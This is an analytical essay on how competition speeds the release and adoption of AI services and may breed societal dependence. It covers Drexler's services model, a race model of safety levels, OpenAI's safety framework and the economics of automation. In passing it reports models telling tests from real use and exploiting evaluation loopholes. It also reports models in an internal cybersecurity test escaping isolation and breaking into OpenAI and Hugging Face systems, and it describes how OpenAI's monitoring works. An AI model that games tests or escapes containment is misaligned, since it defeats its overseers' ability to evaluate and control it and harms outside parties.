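# Competition to deploy AI services and society's dependence on them

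## AI services and the argument from competition to dependence

The term *AI service* describes an AI system by the task it performs for a user, whatever its internal design. Examples include programs that translate contracts, check invoices or answer calls for a bank. One argument about the risks of AI starts from the rapid spread of such services since 2022. Developers (the organisations that build AI models and sell or release them) launch services, and adopters (the firms, public bodies, armed forces and individuals that use them) take them up, partly because each fears falling behind its rivals. Wide use turns into dependence. If that dependence extends to the decisions that set a society's direction, people may lose the ability to change that direction, even though no machine tried to take power. The picture of AI behind this argument comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019)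 by Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

### Drexler's model

Much of the earlier writing on very capable AI pictured it as an agent, a single system that plans and acts in the world to achieve a goal and may rewrite itself to do so better. If such a system could take on any task a human can, researchers would call it an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent. Drexler proposed starting instead with services, meaning "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client may be a person or another program. His approach starts with a wanted behaviour and asks how engineers could produce it, whereas the older approach started with a complex system and asked how it would behave. Software engineers already think this way when they split a large function into smaller ones, specify what each must deliver to the others and leave open how each works inside.

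Broad services use narrower ones. A self-driving car that takes spoken orders combines vision, planning and speech recognition, and some services only coordinate others. But no fixed collection covers every task, since new tasks keep turning up. Drexler therefore identifies general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities, and treats that ability as one more service. When a client asks for something no existing system does, development services interpret the request, propose designs, build and test a system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Drexler calls a collection of services that can cover nearly any task, at a human level or far above it, comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He intends "comprehensive" to mean the same as "general" in AGI.

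In the model, if advances in AI make it possible to automate every human task step by step, they also make it possible to automate the parts of AI research that people still do. Advances in AI will then speed up AI research, which brings further advances. In 2019 this automation was modest, with programs searching for better network designs within limits that humans had set. Even a much faster version of this loop does not require a system that modifies itself, because research tools can improve the next generation of tools while a customer's product stays fixed until developers test and ship a new one.

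Drexler uses machine translation as an example of a service that could be superhuman and still safe. The system takes in a text, outputs a translation and stops. Knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry would make it a better translator, and developers could train it on as much text as they liked. But if developers reward both quality and efficiency, training would favour spending computation only on the current translation. Modelling the system as an agent with preferences about the future of the world would not help explain its behaviour.

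Engineering design is a harder case, because a good design system must model the outside world, make plans and talk to people, the same traits that made earlier writers fear a superintelligent adviser. Drexler divides the job among several components. One talks with the customer and writes an informal description, and another turns that description into a formal specification. The core then repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints, while a library keeps old designs for reuse. No component has the task of improving its own structure or changing the world at large, and any effort a component put into either would count against it in development. Human guidance adds little work here, since finding out what people want is already part of designing something for them.

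CAIS still includes agents as products. A client may well want a system that acts for it over days or weeks, and development services can build one with a stable and limited job. Drexler claims that an open-ended, self-modifying AGI agent adds nothing a buyer would pay for once the other services exist. He still thinks someone is likely to build one unless actively prevented, and he concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. The model is also partly a recommendation, since Drexler describes how developers worked in 2019 and urges them to continue that way. It is therefore less reassuring wherever the market departs from that pattern.

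Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler at length, expected AI development to depart from it. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argued that many complex tasks do not split into parts that humans can specify, and that systems that learn a whole task already outperformed systems that humans had divided into parts. Different services also need many of the same abilities, so combining them in one system takes fewer resources. The model therefore faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo also found the word "service" clear enough for the products of the time but much less clear for far more advanced AI.

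### Present AI and its use

The AI services model remains a good description of commercial AI. Developers sell access by subscription or by volume, and customers choose the tasks. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's more recent restatement, points out that systems with several components dominate, and describes "agentic" products as ways of organising bounded tasks.

In 2019, Drexler expected that translation, aircraft design and computer security would, or readily could, run on largely distinct systems. Today one general model translates, writes code and drafts legal letters, and developers adapt it to each role with further training or instructions. Ngo's point about shared faculties has held up better in this respect. Companies now also commonly sell agents. A customer can give a long piece of software work to one agent, or to a team in which one agent divides the job and others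 carry out the pieces. These agents are services by Drexler's definition because they work for a client, but the client specifies a result and leaves most of the steps open. Shared models matter more for dependence than agents do, because if thousands of services run on a few models, the failure or withdrawal of one model disrupts many tasks at once.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on the method of counting. The best official US series comes from the Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses the same data, shows that it had reached 24.6% by the survey covering 21 September to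 4 October. The share varies widely with firm size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) averaged the six latest surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

A count of firms gives small and large firms equal weight. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weighted firms by employment, the share using AI in the months around the turn of the year was 32% instead of 18%. That closes more than half of the gap to the 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cites an even higher figure from payment records, 55.9% for September 2026, but the sample consists of businesses that use the payments company Ramp.

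Among consumers, OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT. That figure may count some people twice, because OpenAI acknowledges in its own study that multiple accounts and devices create duplicates, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. OpenAI's products for longer work, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex, had more than 35 million weekly users in September, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of the ChatGPT figure.

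None of these figures measures dependence. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, yet the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A firm that has noticed no effect from a tool could presumably give it up without much difficulty. The survey appeared in February 2026, and both the tools and their use have changed since, so it serves only as a baseline.

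### The four premises

The argument from competition to dependence runs as follows.

1. AI comes as services for most tasks.
2. Competition speeds the release and adoption of these services beyond what the actors would jointly choose.
3. Wide use becomes dependence, a state in which losing the services would do large harm that nobody could quickly repair.
4. Dependence reaches the services that coordinate other activity, and the decisions that set a society's direction.

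Conclusion: society may lose the ability to correct its course.

Correcting course here means noticing that a policy or technology has gone wrong and changing it. That takes people who understand the situation well enough to judge it, have the authority to act, and can bear the consequences of acting. Dependence could weaken each of these even if no AI system has a goal of its own. The conclusion is modest ("may lose"), and a defender of the argument has to say how likely each step is. For example, if someone gives the first premise an 80% chance of being true, and each later premise an 80% chance if the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

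The premises are separable, and people who disagree about the conclusion often agree on much of the argument for it. One can think that AI will do most tasks but that licensing rules will keep adoption at a sensible pace. One can also accept that adoption will be hasty but expect little dependence, if the services turn out to be as easy to drop as to adopt. Perhaps the most natural way to reject the conclusion is to accept the first three premises and deny the fourth. A modern city depends very heavily on its electricity grid, but the council, not the grid operator, decides whether to build a school or a road. AI differs from electricity in that its output includes advice and decisions, so the fourth premise is not absurd, but it needs its own argument.

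The first premise comes from Drexler, but he rejects the fourth. He argues that leaders have time to weigh strategic choices and can get good options from AI without letting it choose among them. Ngo, by contrast, expected pressure for efficiency to push humans out of the loop.

There is less material on the third premise. Section 14 of Drexler's report, on the risks of a world of AI services, has headings for five dangers: people could use the services to build dangerous AGI agents; the services could strengthen bad actors; they could disrupt business models, employment, privacy or military security; they could be seductive or addictive, pleasing the people they harm; and interacting services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour. General dependence is not among the headings. The closest is addictive services, but the problem there is that the service itself does harm. A hospital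 that can no longer run its wards without a scheduling service may have an excellent service, and its problems begin when the service fails or when the hospital wants to do things differently.

### How rivals can adopt faster than either would like

The second premise rests on two ideas from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the chooser. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. The two ideas combine in an invented example in which two accountancy firms, A and B, each earn 3 million a year. A new tool drafts audit reports quickly, but it makes errors that its developer will need another year to find. A firm that adopts the tool now loses 1 million to those errors. If its rival waits, the adopter also wins clients worth 2 million. In each cell, the first number is A's profit and the second is B's,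 in millions.

| | B waits | B adopts now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts now** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A earns 4 by adopting and 3 by waiting. If B adopts, A earns 2 by adopting and 1 by waiting. Adopting now is therefore A's dominant strategy, and by symmetry it is B's. Both adopt and earn 2 each, though each would have earned 3 if both had waited. This happens because adopting raises a firm's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, whatever the other firm does, and neither firm takes this externality into account. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The firms could escape it by agreeing to wait, provided that each could check on the other and competition law allowed the agreement.

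But whether the trap arises depends on the numbers. Let *e* be the cost of the errors, *s* the value of the clients that a lone adopter captures, and *g* any gain that comes at nobody's expense, such as hours of work saved. A firm profits from adopting, whatever its rival does, when *g* + *s* is greater than *e*. If both adopt, they profit only when *g* is greater than *e*. Competition therefore pushes them into a joint loss when *e* lies between *g* and *g* + *s*. In the table *g* is 0, *e* is 1 and *s* is 2, so this condition holds. If the tool also saved each firm work worth 1.5, the same rivalry would drive both to adopt, and each would end up better off, at 3.5.

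A rush to adopt is therefore weak evidence for the second premise. Rivals hurry in both the good case and the bad one, and telling the cases apart requires an estimate of *e*, part of which may not be known until years later. The table also omits some of the people affected. Clients may get cheaper audits, which is a reason to adopt quickly. But investors may lose money on errors that cost the accountants nothing, and in that case even two firms that could agree on a date would choose one that is too early.

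## Why AI developers release earlier than they might choose to

AI developers know much less than the two accountancy firms, which knew what the tool's errors would cost and how many clients a rival would win. Developers decide how carefully to test an AI model before anyone can say how likely it is to do serious harm, and often without knowing who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race under that kind of uncertainty. The paper is about the race to build the first very powerful AI, not the sale of services, but its model can be used to calculate exactly how far rivalry reduces caution, and its assumptions are simple enough to compare with a real market.

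### A model of the race

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Whatever precautions the other teams took, the winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level.

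A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the more capable team usually wins, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

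Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, when they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then face the same choice, and a Nash equilibrium is a level *s* that no team would want to leave on its own. To find it, suppose every team has chosen *s* and one considers cutting its level by a tiny amount ε.

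The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Wherever the best rival's capability happens to lie, the team's own capability has a chance of ε/μ of falling in the narrow band just below it, where the extra ε turns defeat into victory. A win is worth *s* to the team, while a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each defeat turned into a victory gains it *se*. Against this, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The team has no reason to move when the gain equals the loss:

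*se*ε/μ = ε/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the full result is *s* = min(1, μ/(*ne*)), which agrees with the paper. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. More teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so has less to lose by making its own victory riskier. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five still choose only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Enmity would have to fall to 0.2 before five teams chose complete safety.

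In the model, teams that know more about their position race less safely. If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses a level of precaution *s* = *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), up to the maximum of 1. With two teams (*n* = 2) and full enmity (*e* = 1), this is *x*/2. Even a team at the top of the capability range then takes only the precautions (0.5) that every team would take if no capabilities were known, and any weaker team takes fewer.

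If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must cut its own level to just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is how much worse the runner-up considers a rival's safe win than its own. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking if *s* is Δ/*e* or lower, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A close race is therefore dangerous even when the more capable team is certain to win, because a small lead forces that team to keep its safety level low.

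The chances of disaster for μ = 1, worked out from the paper's formulas, are as follows.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but this is a weak argument for secrecy. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, secrecy can also prevent the trust that teams would need for an agreement.

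### From a single race to a market

A market for AI services differs from this race mainly in that no developer wins permanently. A developer that releases a month late may lose customers for that month and win them back with its next model. Coming second is therefore much better than a value of *e* near 1 implies, which favours caution. But the race also starts again with each release, which gives developers many opportunities to reduce their precautions slightly in response to each other. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching the equilibrium in this way.

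The model includes only the winner's precautions, but in a market many developers' services are in use at once, and any of them may fail. If five developers each run an independent 10% risk of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 41%. New entrants therefore add to the total risk even if their arrival doesn't make anyone less careful.

In the model, a disaster also ruins the team that causes it. Most failures of an AI service are smaller, and much of the harm falls on people other than the developer. This externality gives the developer less reason for caution than the teams in the model have. However, smaller failures leave developers time to learn and to add safeguards after release. In the model, every gain in safety also reduces progress by an equal amount, but some safety work improves the product. For example, a customer who gives an agent a long task wants it to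 follow instructions.

For these reasons, the percentages in the table are weak evidence about real developers. The model is more useful for predicting the direction of change. Precautions should weaken when rivals draw level or release first, and recover when a lead widens or hostility falls. Developers' statements and actions in 2025 and 2026 provide a rough check on these predictions.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

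Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each one requires. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, and that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds and covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it. Severe harm, in the framework's definition, means that thousands of people die or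 suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

Under the "marginal risk" section of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, to "avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It must share information to show that they are more protective. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), states the policy more bluntly as "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line.

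The conditions are stricter than the announcement's short version suggests. If two developers had the same clause and kept to it, they could not push each other into lowering their protections, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. Protections would fall only if at least one developer was outside the arrangement, but one would be enough. In the race model, suppose four developers hold *s* at 0.9 and a fifth releases at 0.3. The clause would allow all four to come down to just above 0.3, provided each judged that its own step added no meaningful risk. Each could be right about its own step even if the four steps together added considerable risk.

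OpenAI also makes that judgement itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Rivals' conduct can also affect ordinary releases, because the framework lists the baseline risk from other developers' models among the grounds the group can use to decide whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce when the group uses that ground.

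The clause shows that OpenAI expected pressure from less careful rivals and wanted room to respond, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so. OpenAI would have to state publicly that it was using the clause, and its August 2026 statements on its model Astra describe tighter safeguards without citing rivals' releases as a justification. OpenAI still used the 2025 text as its reference on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* linked to it. In May 2026, OpenAI had added a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

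### Testing time and the pace of releases

The evidence on testing time is thinner. When the 2025 framework came out, the AI news site The Decoder mentioned recent reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its main model of 2023. The *Financial Times* later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

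Releases have become more frequent. In April 2025 OpenAI listed six releases for which it had published safety findings, from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. They came out about two months apart on average, and the last four came out within five weeks. The list includes products built on existing models, so OpenAI produced new models less often than this.

OpenAI attributes faster releases to advances in reasoning, which let developers improve a model with less new training. It therefore built automated tests to match the "faster cadence", with slower expert studies to check that the tests measure the right things. Reviewers can examine a small change as thoroughly as a large one in less time, so OpenAI expects most releases to reuse earlier safeguards. It ordinarily requires no extra measures when it compresses or fine-tunes a model that stayed below the High threshold, unless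 it has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

Pre-release tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Testers would need more time with each model to reach the same confidence, but they have less time when releases are rapid.

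More frequent releases and shorter reviews are consistent with competitive pressure, but they don't show that competition caused them. A monopolist with a cheaper way to improve its models would also release them more often. Showing that competition shortened the reviews would require cases in which a developer moved a launch forward because of a competitor's launch, along with evidence of which tests it dropped to do so.

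### Slowing down and holding back

The strongest evidence against the idea that developers release earlier than they might choose to is OpenAI's handling of Astra, an upcoming model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

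Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

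A developer that always put speed first would not have slowed down, so the framework seems to have had some effect, even though OpenAI both wrote it and enforces it. But the slowdown came after an accident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately reduced safeguards for the test, but nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

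The delay was also short. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and described the safeguards for its release. Astra has since gone on sale. OpenAI's framework had called for it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, while the classification was still uncertain, OpenAI halted some work and let other work continue under the new controls. This could be seen as a sensible response to uncertain evidence or as a lenient interpretation of its own rule.

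OpenAI has also argued that a developer which holds back alone can lose ground, and that its own pause weakened its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post. The company wants common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. This is the pattern in the accountancy example, where each firm would rather wait if the other waited too. OpenAI's account comes from an interested party, since a company near the front may gain from rules that hold its challengers back. It is also unclear whether competition law lets developers agree on a pace.

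The same proposal offers a test case for the race model's result on information. OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text over time, partly to help create a common measure of progress. Rivals who can see how close they are may cut corners, as the teams in the model do. But an agreement on thresholds cannot work unless developers can tell when someone has reached one. The measure is therefore likely to help only if developers also agree on thresholds.

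By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were also questioning whether some models should be released at all. Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, writes that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, lists three options that staff were discussing: keeping future models for internal use, selling narrower products with limited outside access, or no longer training stronger models.

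Anonymous sources cannot show how common these doubts are among staff, or whether they affect company decisions. But the report is evidence that developers do not always sell a model as soon as it works, since both companies evidently have models well ahead of their products. Some of that gap is ordinary preparation time, so it cannot all be attributed to caution.

### Use inside the company

A developer that holds back a product can still use the model internally to write software, run experiments and help design its successor. In the race model, this would raise the developer's capability in the next round. A developer could therefore delay release and still be racing, while rivals and regulators would be less able to see its progress.

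OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, with its own tests and monitoring. This makes sense because the models that broke into Hugging Face were not products, and they escaped during a safety test. According to Mills, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

This means the second premise needs revising. Competition can hurry a model's training and internal use as well as its sale, but the evidence for restraint is mostly about sale. OpenAI's August pause is an exception, because it interrupted training. For dependence on AI services, early release matters most, because outsiders can depend only on what they can use. For accidents, the release date may matter less than the date the developer first gives a model tools and network access.

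### Does oversight have to slow research?

Drexler disputes that competition must make developers choose between speed and safety. Section 24 of *Reframing Superintelligence* distinguishes three human roles in AI research. People can participate by carrying out steps of the work, which may cause delay. They can guide it by setting objectives and judging results. They can also monitor it by tracking where information and resources go and what the resulting components can do, so that they can intervene when something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the cycle in which AI tools improve other AI tools, so developers could automate every step of that cycle, run it as fast as they liked and still keep the human roles that matter for safety.

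Drexler adds that basic research need not affect the outside world directly. New algorithms and training methods do harm only once somebody builds them into an application.

OpenAI's monitoring system of August 2026 is close to what Drexler had in mind. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In normal operation, no person intervenes between steps.

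Even if oversight sits outside the research cycle, as Drexler claims, it can still compete with research for computers. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computation used to run a model) of the runs it monitors. A developer with a fixed stock of computers would therefore get about a sixth less work from those runs. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on the work it judged riskiest and left some runs with tools unmonitored.

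The incident also weakens the separation between research and the world. Current research includes training and testing agents that write code and use networks, so a containment failure can cause harm outside the lab before anyone has built an application. Drexler claimed that research *need not* have direct effects on the world. That was not true at OpenAI that summer, though better isolation may make it true again.

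In the neighbouring section on human guidance, Drexler adds that AI tools for design, testing and monitoring can make safe systems cheaper to produce, which partly offsets the temptation to take risks. The race model can include this effect if each unit of safety reduces progress by *k* units, so that a team's score is *c* − *ks*. The equilibrium becomes *s* = min(1, μ/(*kne*)). With μ = 1 and full enmity, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60% for five teams, and from 50% to zero for two. Safeguards that slow progress less could thus reduce risk as much as lower enmity would, without requiring rivals to trust each other.

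Even so, section 24 barely discusses the release of services. Drexler explicitly excludes applications because they affect people directly and many need repeated development with extensive human involvement. A developer can cut this slow work short to launch before a rival.

### Do customers, courts and reputation reward safety?

A more familiar objection is that unsafe products lose money. Customers leave, injured people sue, and a damaged reputation is hard to repair. If these losses are large enough, a developer has selfish reasons to test for as long as it would under a joint agreement, and competition for trust may even improve safety.

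Competition works well against faults that buyers can see and suffer from. A company whose coding agent deletes customers' files will hear about it within hours. Competition works less well when customers like the thing that harms them. Drexler, who is otherwise optimistic about competition, warns that if developers of AI advisers measure success by demand, "advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful". He compares such advice to news that spreads whether or not it is true and food that stimulates appetite regardless of health. Buyers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as an attack that somebody else carries out with the same model.

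Liability is meant to cover harm to strangers, but developers can pay only so much before going bankrupt. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage and the developer can pay at most $100 billion, the expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $1 billion, even if the courts trace every loss to the release. The harms in OpenAI's framework begin at about the scale where this limit starts to matter. For smaller harms, liability could come much closer to making developers pay the full cost.

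Developers sometimes take precautions that their customers have no obvious reason to demand. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Fear of blame, conscience and the prospect of regulation are all plausible motives. But the companies still released the models, relying on the safeguards instead of waiting longer.

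So the market gives developers good reasons to fix visible faults, but weaker reasons to prevent rare disasters or harm to outsiders. Even visible faults delay a release only to the extent that buyers are willing to wait for a better product, and many buyers are under pressure from their own competitors.

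## Why firms, governments and armed forces adopt AI because their rivals do

The accountancy firms lost money because their new tool made errors. Firms can also harm each other with a tool that works perfectly, if it replaces workers who would have spent their wages on what the firms sell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this case in *The AI Layoff Trap* and conclude that competing firms automate more jobs than is good for their own profits.

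### From lost wages to lost sales

The model has *N* identical firms in one sector, and each chooses what share α of its jobs to automate. Replacing a worker who earns *w* with AI that costs *c* saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, so each further job is harder to automate. Fitting AI to the next job costs *k*α, where *k* measures how fast this cost rises as α grows.

A displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage *w*, through a new job or public support. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products, so each automated job reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*. Since the *N* firms share those sales equally, the firm that automated the job loses only ℓ/*N* in sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

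A firm keeps automating until the saving from automating one more job (*s*), minus the firm's share of the lost sales (ℓ/*N*), equals the cost of fitting AI to that job. This gives α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If the firms chose together, they would count the whole loss, and α would be (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

This example in dollars uses parameters from one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations. Seven firms each have 1,000 jobs at $50,000 a year. AI can do a job for $15,000, so automating it saves $35,000. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the wage and would have spent half of the lost income in the sector, so the sector's sales fall by $17,500, or $2,500 per firm. The cost of integrating AI into the next job is $50,000 multiplied by the share of jobs already automated. Each firm automates 65% of its jobs, because at that point integrating the next one costs $32,500, which equals the $35,000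 saving minus the firm's own $2,500 loss in sales. If the seven firms acted together, they would count the full $17,500 loss and stop at 35%.

The table gives one firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, compared with a world in which nobody automates.

| | Six rivals automate 35% | Six rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm automates 35%** | 3.06 | −1.44 |
| **Firm automates 65%** | 5.31 | 0.81 |

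Automating 65% earns the firm $2.25 million more in either column, so it is the dominant strategy. All seven firms choose it and earn $0.81 million each, instead of the $3.06 million each would earn at the joint choice. Workers' total income, including what displaced workers recover, is also 28% lower than it would be at the joint choice.

Over-automation increases with the number of competing firms. A single firm would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of sales. Two firms would each automate 52.5%, and a very large number of firms would approach 70%. Cheaper AI raises the level that competing firms choose and the level that would be best for them jointly by the same amount. AI that produces more than the worker it replaces widens the gap between the two levels, because each firm then also hopes to take sales from the others, but these gains cancel out when all firms automate.

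### Agreements and taxes

Even if every firm can see the problem, a firm can gain from an agreement to limit automation and still earn more by leaving it. Suppose four of the seven firms choose their automation level jointly. They settle on 50%, because they consider the group's four-sevenths share of the lost sales rather than one firm's one-seventh. Each member earns $1.38 million, up from $0.81 million without the agreement, while the three outsiders each earn $2.31 million without limiting their automation. A member that left would earn $1.56 million, even after the remaining three raised their limit to 55%.

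Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also describe practical obstacles to an agreement to limit automation. Firms cannot easily observe how much of a rival's work AI does. Automation is also expensive to undo, so retaliation would come too late to stop a firm that breaks the agreement.

They favour a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss that the job imposes on rivals. In the example, this is six-sevenths of $17,500, or $15,000. A firm facing that tax stops automating at 35% without having to trust its rivals. In the model, a universal basic income would not have this effect, because it adds the same amount to sales however much a firm automates. A tax on profits would not work either, because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation and so leaves the most profitable level unchanged.

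Retraining reduces the problem. If displaced workers recovered 80% of their wages instead of 30%, the gap between how much firms automate when they compete and how much they would choose jointly would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 9. At full recovery it would disappear. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. The case for the tax depends on η, the share of wages that displaced workers recover, which nobody yet knows for AI.

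### How far the model reaches

The model covers one sector, one period and identical firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider these simplifications conservative, mainly because layoffs in one sector also reduce spending in others. Layoffs do have that effect, but workers in a real industry spend very little of their income on its products (accountants, for example, rarely hire accountants), so λ = 0.5 makes sense only if the "sector" is a large part of the economy. At that scale, governments and central banks can support total spending, and the model leaves out monetary policy.

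The losses are also measured in money income. In the basic model, output stays constant when spending falls, so the price drops and buyers get the same goods for less. The model doesn't count that saving in either workers' income or firms' profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a version of this point for more productive AI. The trap could still exist after accounting for prices, but the claim that "both sides lose" is weaker than it first appears.

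### An AI race among traders

Financial trading is a purer case of rivalry, because much of what one trader gains from a mispriced share another loses. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models investment institutions that use AI to find predictable patterns in prices. Alpha is traders' term for the return from such a pattern beyond the normal reward for risk.

Trading on a pattern moves prices and so uses the pattern up. Institutions whose AI systems learn from similar data find the same patterns at the same time, which speeds this up. Meng and Chen measure the speed by a half-life, the time in which a pattern loses half its excess return:

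*h* = ln 2/(θ + δ),

where θ is the natural rate of decay and δ is the extra decay from AI trading. They set θ at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months without AI. With 70% of institutions using AI, their estimate is 18 months. The extra decay would then be about 0.027 a month, more than twice the natural rate.

Early adopters of AI make money. As others follow, the gain shrinks until it only covers the cost of the AI, but an institution that gives up its AI is even worse off. It has to compete with faster rivals, and its managers risk their reputations by doing something different from their peers. Meng and Chen call this a Red Queen equilibrium, after the Lewis Carroll character who runs to stay in the same place. In their model, the equilibrium exists only if managers care enough about their reputations.

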